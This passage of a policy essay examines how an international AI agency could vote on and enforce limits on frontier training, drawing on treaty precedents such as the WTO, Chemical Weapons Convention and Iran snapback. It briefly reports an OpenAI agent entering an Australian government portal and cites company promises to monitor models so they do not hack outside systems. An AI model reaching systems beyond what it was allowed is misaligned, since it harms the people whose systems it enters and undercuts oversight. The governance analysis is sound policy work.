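The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages, so it would begin close to one of the last two rows of the table. At that point only the founders' separate approval would restrain the United States. MacAskill's main text requires this approval, but the draft treaty in his appendix leaves it out, so under the draft the United States could at first decide everything alone, including amendments. The simplest fix is to add the founders' approval to the treaty. The treaty could also require two thirds of all 100 shares, sold or unsold.

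The list of major decisions also omits approving a large training run outside the project and raising the limit on such runs. If these counted as ordinary decisions, the United States could let its own companies do what the treaty was meant to prevent. MacAskill offers the list as a sketch, so this is easy to fix, but it shows how much depends on which decisions count as major.

With those changes, the project could stop the United States from doing anything that needs its permission, such as deploying a new model. But it could not vote to take any step against the United States, because under a two-thirds rule any member with more than a third of the votes can block a decision. To change that, the treaty would have to lower the American share to a third or less, or add something like Intelsat's later rule, which let nearly all the governors together outvote the largest member.

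Weighting votes by investment also suits a jointly owned project better than an inspectorate. A state that pays for half of a data centre has a fair claim to half the say in how to use it, but the payment gives that state no similar claim to half the votes on whether it broke a rule.

### Why fix the shares

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that votes should be weighted and fixed. With one vote per country, Barbados would have about 1,200 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes were instead proportional to population, a country could gain power by increasing its population, which might become easy after AGI, particularly if digital minds counted as citizens.

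Forethought admits that the two aims conflict, because weights that are proportionate today could become very disproportionate later. The 52 per cent figure is already disproportionate to population, since the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. MacAskill defends it mainly as what the US government might accept.

He deals with changing circumstances by proposing another temporary agreement, under which members would negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the draft has no rule for what happens if they fail to agree. Intelsat's temporary rules continued, and if the United States controlled AGI, it might be happy to let these continue too. A treaty could automatically lower the American share at the deadline, for example to 40 per cent, unless the members agreed otherwise.

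### States with little say

Most countries would have almost no influence. If about 190 countries shared the 10 per cent for states in good standing, half of it equally and half by population, India would get about 0.9 per cent and Barbados about 0.03. The board would seat only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, so neither would get a seat this way. Developing countries have long complained that they have too little influence in the IMF.

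MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control, because the likely alternative is control by the United States alone. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits, access to some of its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But they would depend on the project to keep that promise, and they could not outvote the United States if the project broke it.

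Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people matters far more than extending the coalition to everybody. By that measure, the other founders add little. The United States has about 340 million people and the nine founders about 760 million, so the coalition roughly doubles the number represented, while including the whole world would multiply it by another eleven. The better argument for the coalition is that its other members could resist an American government that became authoritarian. Their votes would let them do so only on major decisions, which is why MacAskill adds physical safeguards such as kill switches and divided model weights.

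He calls the proposal tentative, expects many details to be wrong, and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and too much power in one project. He thinks well-regulated private companies might do better. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks commercial incentives may do more to make AI systems behave as intended.

### The test case with weighted votes

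If the agency in the test case used MacAskill's voting rules and all the shares carried votes, the inspectors' finding would get 48 per cent and fail even with the support of every other member.

If a finding is an ordinary decision, the United States can go further and pass a resolution that no violation took place, or order the inspectors to close the file. Making findings major decisions would prevent this, because the United States would need the support of five other founders to clear itself. Neither side could then settle the case, so it would stay open.

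The other members have a better chance of stopping the planned release. If the charter requires a major decision before any company can release a new frontier model, the United States has to win the vote. Allies that abstain would then help block the release, whereas on a board like the IAEA's their abstentions would not count. The rule should cover every frontier model, since the United States denies that this one came from an illegal run. But that would also let four founders hold up a legal model.

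Under the Intelsat rule of 1971, the agency could even adopt the finding. On a board of 24, the finding would need 21 votes, so it would pass if the United States voted no and two allies abstained, but not if a third ally also abstained.

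## Would the strongest state join an agency that could overrule it?

The US government said repeatedly in 2026 that no such agency should exist, whatever its voting rules. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the fullest case in New Delhi in February, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

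He argued that people in different countries need different things from AI, so governments should make the rules locally. In his view, a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also thought central control, even in the name of safety, made tyranny more likely. He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying the world had left it unrealised for decades.

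President Trump relied more on rivalry with China. In the General Assembly on 22 September, he presented AI as a race that the United States was winning "by a lot" and had to keep winning. Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The administration now calls all AI "superintelligence". Kratsios accepted talks at the UN but said they must not "drift towards global governance", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He said American legislators would regulate for Americans, and he advised other governments to do the same for their own people.

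The United States still cooperates on AI when nobody can outvote it. It signed the New Delhi summit declaration a year after refusing to sign the Paris one, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes. It also leads Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on AI supply chains. In June, State Department official Jacob Helberg offered the group "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to global governance, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

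Kratsios's argument is strongest for AI that people use within their own country. India and Norway can reasonably have different rules for AI in schools. The argument is much weaker when a company's tests reach systems in another country. After an OpenAI agent entered a government portal in Australia, Australian legislators could tighten the rules for AI in Australia, but they could not supervise the company's next test.

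### The White House accord

The American alternative to an agency is for companies to check themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to:

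- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, and ensure that they do not hack outside systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit while meeting different standards.

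These promises overlap with the scientists' October requests, since both cover keeping AI systems contained. The disagreement is mostly about who checks that the promises are kept. The new Super Intelligence Force, which the White House launched in early October to study the risks, is also an American body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) describes the force's purpose as securing American leadership in AI and protecting the American people's interests.

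The accord could still make an international agency easier to create later. If the audits become routine, the companies will already have records that an inspector could use. A future American government might let an agency read the auditors' reports long before it let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

### What the other powers want

The other permanent members that spoke in the Security Council debate took a different view. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, argued that governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

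The American companies also agreed more with these governments than with their own. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Council for international standards and fast incident reporting, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common tests for models, better verification and an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons.

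*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Xi's. But being isolated in a debate does the United States little harm, and calling for a framework commits a government to much less than promising to obey a vote against its own companies. China has a particular reason to favour international rules, because limits on frontier training would constrain the leading country most. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) quotes Xi as saying in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

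The United States did not soften its position on global rules in the autumn. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Britain continued to work with Washington. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that Britain was one of nine partners that signed a Pax Silica declaration on technology and supply chains with the United States on 15 November.

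Trump's talks with China are poor evidence that he might accept a majority vote, because he would have a veto over anything the two governments agreed.

His successor may think differently. States took more than ten years to negotiate the ban on chemical weapons, and if an AI treaty took even a third as long, a different president would be in office when it was finished. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, though she is only one of 435 representatives.

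### Agreements the United States refused

Strong states often join bodies that can outvote them. Forethought summarises a survey of 266 international organisations, which found that about 45 per cent decide by majority and 35 per cent by unanimity. But organisations that deal with security are more likely than others to require unanimity, and frontier AI increasingly looks like a security matter.

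The UN Security Council has a veto because the great powers would not have joined the United Nations without one. In 1944 the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, told senators that their country would not stay in the planned organization for a day without it. The Soviet Union was at least as firm. At the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led the smaller states' resistance. He would accept a veto over the use of force but wanted to remove it from the peaceful settlement of disputes.

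Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, warned the smaller states that if they defeated the veto, they could go home and report that they had also torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them. Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The Senate approved the Charter that July by 89 votes to 2.

The smaller states had good reason to take the threat seriously, because the United States had never joined the League of Nations. The Senate rejected membership even though the League's Council normally needed unanimity, which would have given the United States a veto there too. A veto may be necessary to bring in the strongest state, but it is not always enough.

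The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, is a more recent example. In 1982, President Reagan refused to sign the treaty that created it. He objected that the United States would have too little influence over decisions, and that amendments could bind it without the Senate's approval.

In 1994 other governments rewrote the mining rules largely to meet these objections. The Authority's Council has 36 members. A substantive decision normally needs two thirds of the votes, and it fails if a majority in any of four chambers opposes it. These chambers represent large consumers of the minerals, large investors, large exporters, and developing countries. The agreement reserves one of the four seats in the consumers' chamber for the United States, which could block a decision if two of the other three members joined it. The Council needs consensus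 to decide how to share mining revenue, so the United States could block such a decision alone.

The Clinton administration signed the revised agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, exactly enough to block a treaty, which needs a two-thirds majority. Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted votes. This explains why the United States refused to join in 1982 better than why it has stayed out in the three decades since the revision. During that time, opponents in the Senate have objected to any international control over mining and to paying royalties to an international body.

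The United States has also found a way to allow seabed mining without the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 US law for American companies to mine in international waters.

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. When governments negotiated its statute in 1998, the United States wanted the Security Council to control which cases reached the Court, which would have given Washington a veto over them. Most other states refused, and the statute was adopted by 120 votes to 7, with the United States and China both opposed. Staying out does not fully exempt a country's citizens, because the Court can try them for crimes committed on a member's territory.

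Because Afghanistan had joined the Court, American soldiers there were under its jurisdiction. In 2020, after judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan, Trump's first administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor. His second administration renewed the sanctions in 2025, after the Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and by the end of that year it had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. Yet in 2011 the United States had voted in the Security Council to refer Libya to the Court.

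An AI agency could face the same problem if it acted against companies from non-member states. Suppose the United States stays out and the members ban an American model from their markets after the agency finds it dangerous. The American government might join to gain a say in the agency's decisions, but judging by its treatment of the Court, it might instead sanction the inspectors.

### Agreements it accepted

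The United States agreed to binding rulings when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, and it had asked for them. Under the earlier trading rules, a country that lost a case could block the ruling, and the United States, which brought many complaints, wanted to end this.

Congress approved membership of the World Trade Organization by 288 votes to 146 in the House and 76 to 24 in the Senate. To win over sceptics, President Clinton agreed with Senator Bob Dole on a panel of American judges that would review rulings against the United States. If the panel had found three rulings unfair within five years, Congress could have voted on leaving. Congress never created the panel, but the law allowed a vote on withdrawal every five years. The House voted to stay in 2000 and 2005, each time by a large margin.

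The United States accepted adverse WTO rulings for years, though it increasingly complained that the organization's appeal judges were inventing obligations. From 2017 it refused to approve new judges, whose appointment requires the consensus of all members, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. A losing country can now leave a dispute unresolved by appealing, because the appeals body cannot meet. To avoid this, an AI agency would have to fill its posts by majority vote.

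The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, because it deals with security and sends inspectors into private companies. It bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy those they have. Its Executive Council of 41 states decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and no state has a veto. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed dangers like those of AI before and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü led the organisation that carries out the Convention.

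The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, days before it took effect. The decision was easier because an American law of 1985 already required the destruction of most of the country's chemical weapons, so the treaty would mainly disarm others. American manufacturers also estimated that staying out could cost them $600 million a year in exports, because members must restrict their trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

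The Senate attached 28 conditions. One bars inspectors from sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories, even though the treaty allows analysis abroad. Another requires a warrant when a site's owner refuses entry to inspectors. The following year, Congress let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exemption not in the treaty. The United States thus joined without a formal veto in the organisation, but then gave itself something close to one under domestic law.

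In the test case, the American government refuses a second visit on this ground. If Congress had passed a similar law for AI inspections, the refusal would still break the treaty, but officials would be following American law. The other founders could forbid such conditions in the charter, but the Senate might then vote against joining.

### Why it joined some and not others

| Body | What joining offered the United States | What staying out cost it | Notice needed to leave |
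|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority (not joined) | Internationally recognised mining rights | Little so far, because seabed mining has barely begun | 12 months |
| Criminal Court (not joined) | A vote on judges and prosecutors | Little extra, since its soldiers were exposed on members' territory either way | 12 months |
| WTO (joined) | Binding rulings against countries that shut out its exports | Trading rights in more than a hundred economies | 6 months |
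| Chemical Weapons Convention (joined) | Inspection and destruction of other states' weapons | Lost chemical exports | 90 days |

The breadth of an agency's mandate only partly explains whether the United States joins. It has stayed out of the Seabed Authority, which has one of the narrowest mandates of any international body, but belongs to the WTO, whose rules cover most of world trade. It seems to matter more whether a decision could affect something the government considers vital. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, which could imprison American soldiers, but it did join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned weapons it was already destroying.

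The gains from joining and the losses from staying out better distinguish the treaties the United States joined from those it did not. All four treaties include a right to leave, so that right does not distinguish them. The treaties the United States joined have shorter notice periods for leaving, but four cases are too few to draw much from that.

American politics also plays a large part in whether the United States joins. China is a great power with similar reasons to avoid being outvoted, yet it joined the Seabed Authority as well as the WTO and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and stayed out of only the Court. Joining did not ensure that China would comply. In 2016 it rejected an arbitration ruling on the South China Sea made under the same treaty that created the Authority.

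By these standards, the prospects for an AI agency are poor now. The Trump administration sees frontier AI as vital and believes the United States is far ahead, which makes other countries' restraint worth less to it. It would also expect to face more accusations than it made, because most of the leading companies are American. The United States was in the opposite position when it asked for binding trade rulings.

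The United States could become more willing to join if Chinese companies caught up, or if an accident showed that a foreign model could do serious damage on American soil. It gave up some control of Intelsat when it expected its technical lead to shrink. An agency could also begin with rules that Washington expects to invoke against other countries. Amodei's proposed agreement on biological weapons is a good candidate, because American officials worry about foreign models too and the White House accord already covers biosecurity.

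Other states could also make it more expensive to stay out. Kratsios said in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. If those users' governments refused AI from countries without the agency's certification, as Ho and colleagues suggest, American companies would have a strong reason to press for membership. Foreign users probably bring in less money per person than American ones, so the pressure would be weaker than the number of users suggests.

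The founders should also consider how the United States would approve the agreement. A treaty needs the votes of 67 of the 100 senators, while Congress approved joining the WTO through an ordinary law, which needs only a majority in each house. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed the Senate with seven votes to spare, even though hardly anybody in Washington still wanted chemical weapons.

### Leaving as a veto

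Let *d* be how much a member would lose by obeying a decision and *e* how much it would lose by leaving the agency. If the member only compares the two, it stays and obeys when *d* is smaller than *e*, and leaves when *d* is larger. The right to leave therefore works as a de facto veto only over the most damaging decisions, those where *d* exceeds *e*.

A higher *e* weakens this veto but also makes the United States less likely to join. With a right to leave, the most it can lose from a decision is the smaller of *d* and *e*. Suppose it would lose 50 by obeying a ban on a new model and 20 by leaving. It then risks no more than 20 by joining. If the founders raise the loss from leaving to 60, the United States would obey the ban as a member, but it would risk losing 50 by joining.

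The founders can raise *e* by reserving valuable benefits for members. They can also require a notice period, during which a departing state keeps all its obligations.

The effect of a notice period can depend on timing, as it did when the United States tried twice to leave the World Health Organization. It gave a year's notice in July 2020, but President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump gave notice again on his first day back in 2025. No election fell within the notice period this time, and the United States left a year later, owing about $260 million in dues according to the organisation.

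A notice period also needs careful drafting. In March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave after the one remaining day. An AI charter should require a state that suspends or cancels its notice to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

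Leaving the agency should not end a case that has already begun. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but the Court kept its power over crimes committed while the country was a member. In 2025 it took custody of the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, but only because the Philippine government was willing to hand him over. The United States would be very unlikely to do the same with the head of an AI company.

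In the test case, the United States could give notice on the day the inspectors report. If the notice period were 90 days, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would leave the agency on the day the company planned to release the model. If the period were six months, as in the WTO, it would still be a member at the time of the release and could not lawfully allow another run above L until about day 180. A year would be long enough for three runs the size of the disputed one. A government that believes it is in a race would find a year's notice very hard to accept when signing the charter, and hard to respect later.

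## Rules that stop the accused from blocking its own case

Several treaties let an international body act against a member without its consent. They mostly do this by changing what happens when a vote fails. Normally nothing happens, which suits the accused, but under these treaties a failed vote can mean that inspectors enter a site or old sanctions return.

### Inspections that go ahead unless members stop them

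*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The member sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is in order and must inform the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Council can call off the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

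The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both states in the dispute have seats, only the other 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote to stop it. Under this system, called reverse voting, a measure takes effect unless a stated majority votes to block it. It suits a case against the United States, because allies unwilling to vote against Washington could help the inspectors by abstaining.

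The accused state keeps some protection. It may shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, and it may offer the inspectors other evidence in place of full access. It can wait up to 108 hours after they reach the country before letting them into the site. After the inspectors report, the Council considers whether the state broke the treaty. The accused may take part in this review, and Article IX does not bar it from voting if it has a seat on the Council. Substantive decisions need two thirds of the Council, or 28 votes, so it is much easier to send inspectors than to condemn a state.

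No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, and there is no sign that any has since. A state that asks for one may have to reveal what its intelligence services know. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser has embarrassed itself and helped clear its opponent, which may then demand an inspection in return. When Syria's government was suspected of using chemical weapons, inspectors went in with Syrian consent instead. The rule may have deterred some violations, but nobody has tested it against a state that wanted to keep inspectors out.

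In 1984 the United States proposed an even tougher rule, allowing inspections "anytime, anywhere", and many American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, the American military and intelligence agencies began to worry about foreign inspectors at their own secret sites. By 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules. Here, as with the Baruch Plan, it favored strict enforcement most when it expected other countries to be the target.

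The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) gives the Executive Council 96 hours to decide whether to start an inspection, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote. If both have seats, 30 of the remaining 49 members must approve, so 20 can prevent the inspection by abstaining. China had pressed for a high threshold, and the figure of 30 was one of the concessions that won its support.

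Suppose that 16 of the 39 voting members of the chemical weapons council want an inspection, 10 oppose it and 13 would rather not choose. The inspection goes ahead because stopping it takes 31 votes and only 10 states vote to do so. If the council required the same share of votes in favour as the test ban treaty does, approval would take 25 votes, and the 16 supporters would lose.

Once a test ban inspection has begun, the treaty switches to reverse voting. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and continue unless 26 members vote to stop them. Drilling for evidence needs separate approval by a majority. An AI agency could similarly make it easy for inspectors to read a data centre's records and harder for them to examine a model itself.

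The test ban inspections have never been used, because the treaty has not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, which have not ratified it. Although the negotiators gave no state a veto over inspections, this requirement lets any one of the 44 keep the whole treaty from taking effect.

### A veto that works against the target

When Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The American and European governments feared that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, therefore included a "snapback":

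1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notification.
4. Unless the resolution passes, the old sanctions return.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto. As Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains, a permanent member still in the Iran nuclear deal could restore UN sanctions by vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted. France could have done this even if the other 14 members had voted for relief. A Russian veto would not have helped Iran, because it too would have restored the sanctions. By contrast, under the emergency power in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a stricter training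 limit lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it, so either government can end the limit by withholding approval.

The United States first tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after it left the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving had not changed this. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, the Council's president took no action, and most states acted as if the sanctions had not returned. The drafters had specified who could start the procedure but not whether a state could lose that right by leaving the deal.

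France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still parties to the Iran nuclear deal when they started the procedure for restoring sanctions on 28 August 2025. Four Security Council members then voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. On 26 September, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council fails to adopt resolution extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions returned the next day.

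The resolution to continue relief fell five votes short, so it failed without a veto. But the outcome still depended on the Council voting on whether to continue relief rather than whether to impose sanctions. If the nine states that opposed the resolution had proposed new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal.

Russia and China still deny that the sanctions returned. They argue that the three European governments had broken the deal and had no right to start the procedure. A legal paper circulated by the United Nations (2025) adds that those governments first had to exhaust the deal's dispute procedure. Russia and China say Resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions. Iran repeated this argument in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired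 resolution 2231* (2026).

The British ambassador answered that the resolution required only a participant's notification. That reading seems closer to the text, which refers to what the complaining state believes and does not require anyone to confirm it. But no court has ruled on the question, and each side has acted on its own reading.

### How the veto came back

The snapback restored the sanctions automatically, but the Council still had to appoint people to oversee them. A committee of Council members supervises the sanctions and decides by consensus, with help from a panel of experts who look for violations. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how Russia and China kept both from working by opposing an American request to update the sanctions list and rejecting the candidates for the panel. The dispute also prevented the Council from agreeing on chairs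 for its other committees.

Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing Iran. In March 2026 they refused to approve a monthly programme that included a briefing on the sanctions, but the United States, which held the presidency, called the meeting anyway. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda. Because the vote was procedural, Russia could not use its veto, and it lost 11 to 2, with two abstentions.

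In September, the day after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council, the sanctions committee still had no chair or experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The expert panel's mandate was about to run out, and the United States proposed extending it for a year. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that 11 members voted for the extension, but Russia and China vetoed it. The snapback's drafters had dealt with the veto over sanctions but left a veto over renewing the panel.

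Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has debated every veto within ten working days. In the debate on this veto, the British government said the sanctions still bound every state but conceded that the panel would no longer operate (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate, UN sanctions on*). The United States promised an independent panel outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Several governments had already set up such a team for North Korea after Russia ended the UN panel on that country in 2024. These teams can publish what they find, but Russia has no duty to answer their questions.

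Moving the work to an existing organisation without a veto may be more effective. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the treaty's organisation the power to name those responsible. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights, a penalty that Wasil and colleagues also note. An AI agency's charter could similarly allow the full membership to renew the inspectors' mandate by majority vote if another organ could not.

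The permanent members of the Security Council accepted the snapback for use against Iran, which has no veto. No snapback exists against a permanent member. If a snapback with the same wording applied to an AI limit, China could bring back sanctions on the United States even if the other 14 members of the Council objected. The United States would have no reason to agree to that, so an AI agency would need a version that required more than one state to end the benefits.

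### Five votes out of eight

The Iran deal also set rules for access to suspicious sites. Its Joint Commission had eight members: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Iran. If the nuclear inspectors asked to visit an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to reach an agreement with them. If they failed to agree, the commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, by consensus or by five votes out of eight, and Iran then had three days to comply.

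Iran could vote on its own case, but it could not block a decision with only Russia and China on its side, because the United States, the three European states and the European Union had exactly the five votes needed. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four would have needed a vote from Russia, China or Iran itself. A threshold fixed as a number of votes can therefore stop working when one member leaves, so an AI agency should set its threshold as a share of current members.

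There is no public record of the commission voting on access to a site. The procedure also allowed up to 24 days between the inspectors' request and their visit. Traces of uranium are hard to remove in that time, but an AI company could rewrite its training logs in an afternoon.

### Keeping the accused out of the vote

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" when the Security Council deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. The rule covers permanent members, so it can take away their veto. It does not cover decisions on sanctions or the use of force, which fall under another chapter of the Charter.

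The Council has mostly ignored the rule for more than sixty years. Argentina was the last member to clearly obey it, in June 1960, when it did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. In March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft resolution declaring the planned referendum in Crimea invalid. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained. The draft did not invoke the Council's enforcement powers, so there was a good case that Article 27(3) required Russia to abstain. If Russia had done so, the resolution would have passed easily.

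The Charter's rule applies to parties to a "dispute", so states avoid it by denying that they are parties or by calling the matter a "situation". The Council has no neutral judge to decide such questions. Other members also have little reason to insist on the rule, because the permanent members among them may one day want to vote on their own disputes.

The two arms control treaties avoid most of this argument by excluding states according to their role. They exclude the state that requested the inspection and the state due to be inspected, and both can be identified without taking a view on the dispute. An AI charter could similarly exclude the state where the data centre is located and the state where the company has its headquarters.

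Excluding the accused changes little on a large board with equal votes. On the IAEA-style board considered earlier, the United States needed six abstainers to vote against the finding to defeat it, and would need seven if it could not vote itself.

The effect is much greater with weighted votes. If the United States held 52 per cent of the votes and could not use them, the other members would decide the case with their 48 per cent. On MIRI's two-member council, excluding the United States would leave only China to judge its rival, and excluding both would leave no one to decide the case.

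### Rulings that become binding by default

The WTO uses reverse voting for its rulings. A panel of experts hears each dispute and publishes a report, which becomes binding within 60 days unless one of the parties appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it. Rejection is nearly impossible because any one of the 166 members can block it, including the winner of the dispute.

The same rule applies to starting a case. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on additional American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The accused country can refuse such a request once. If the complaining country asks again at the next meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member present agrees to stop it.

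But a losing country can still stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and the seven-seat Appellate Body is empty because the United States has refused to approve new judges.

McLoone (2026) reports that in September the United States blocked the selection of WTO Appellate Body members for the 100th time. According to Third World Network, 130 countries supported a proposal in April to fill all seven seats. The proposal would have passed easily under majority voting.

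The damage to the dispute system is serious but incomplete. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the head of the WTO's legal division counted 25 appeals "into the void", four of them in the past year. Many losing countries have chosen not to appeal, probably because they want others to respect the rulings they win. In 2020 China, Brazil, the European Union and others created their own arrangement for appeals, which binds only the countries that take part. The United States does not take part. The WTO's director-general has urged Indonesia to join, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

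### Budgets, amendments and expiry dates

A determined member can look for any decision that still needs its consent. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's next budget until the others agreed to cut spending on the Appellate Body to a small sum. Amending the dispute rules also requires consensus, so the other members cannot switch to majority voting on appointments without American agreement.

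The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that majority voting can protect a budget. Russia opposed giving the organisation power to name the users of chemical weapons, and in November 2018 it tried to defeat the budget that would pay for this work. The budget passed by 99 votes to 27 because approval required a two-thirds majority rather than consensus.

An expiry date also lets any state that can block renewal end a mandate by waiting. Russia and China ended the work on Iran this way in 2026. The WTO's ban on customs duties for digital goods lapsed the same way in March, after members had renewed it for almost thirty years.

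An AI agency should therefore reverse the default for its staffing and budget as well as for its decisions. The director and the inspectors would stay in office until a majority chose their successors, and the previous year's budget would continue if members could not agree on a new one. An incompetent director would be harder to remove, though fixed terms with short extensions would limit this problem. A budget frozen for several years would cover less of the agency's work as data centres multiplied, but an automatic annual increase would reduce the shortfall.

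### An illustrative procedure for the test case

The procedure below combines these rules. No government has proposed it, and the numbers are illustrative. The board has 35 members, including the United States and China. The United States is the accused, so it may speak but not vote. China may vote because the inspectors brought the case. Of the 34 voting members, 14 support the inspectors, 7 side with the United States and 13 are uncommitted. All thresholds except the one for a finding are shares of all 35 members.

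| Day | Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The inspectors request the logs and the model; the company must preserve both | No vote | Takes effect at once |
| 1 | Deadline for stopping the inspection | Goes ahead unless 27 members vote to stop it | At most 20 would vote to stop it, so it goes ahead |
| 4 | The inspectors arrive; the company may not release the model until they report | No vote | The United States admits or refuses them |
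| 25 | The inspectors report, if admitted | No vote | The hold on the release ends unless they find a breach |
| 32 | Vote on a finding | Majority of votes cast | Adopted by 14 to 7 if the uncommitted members abstain |
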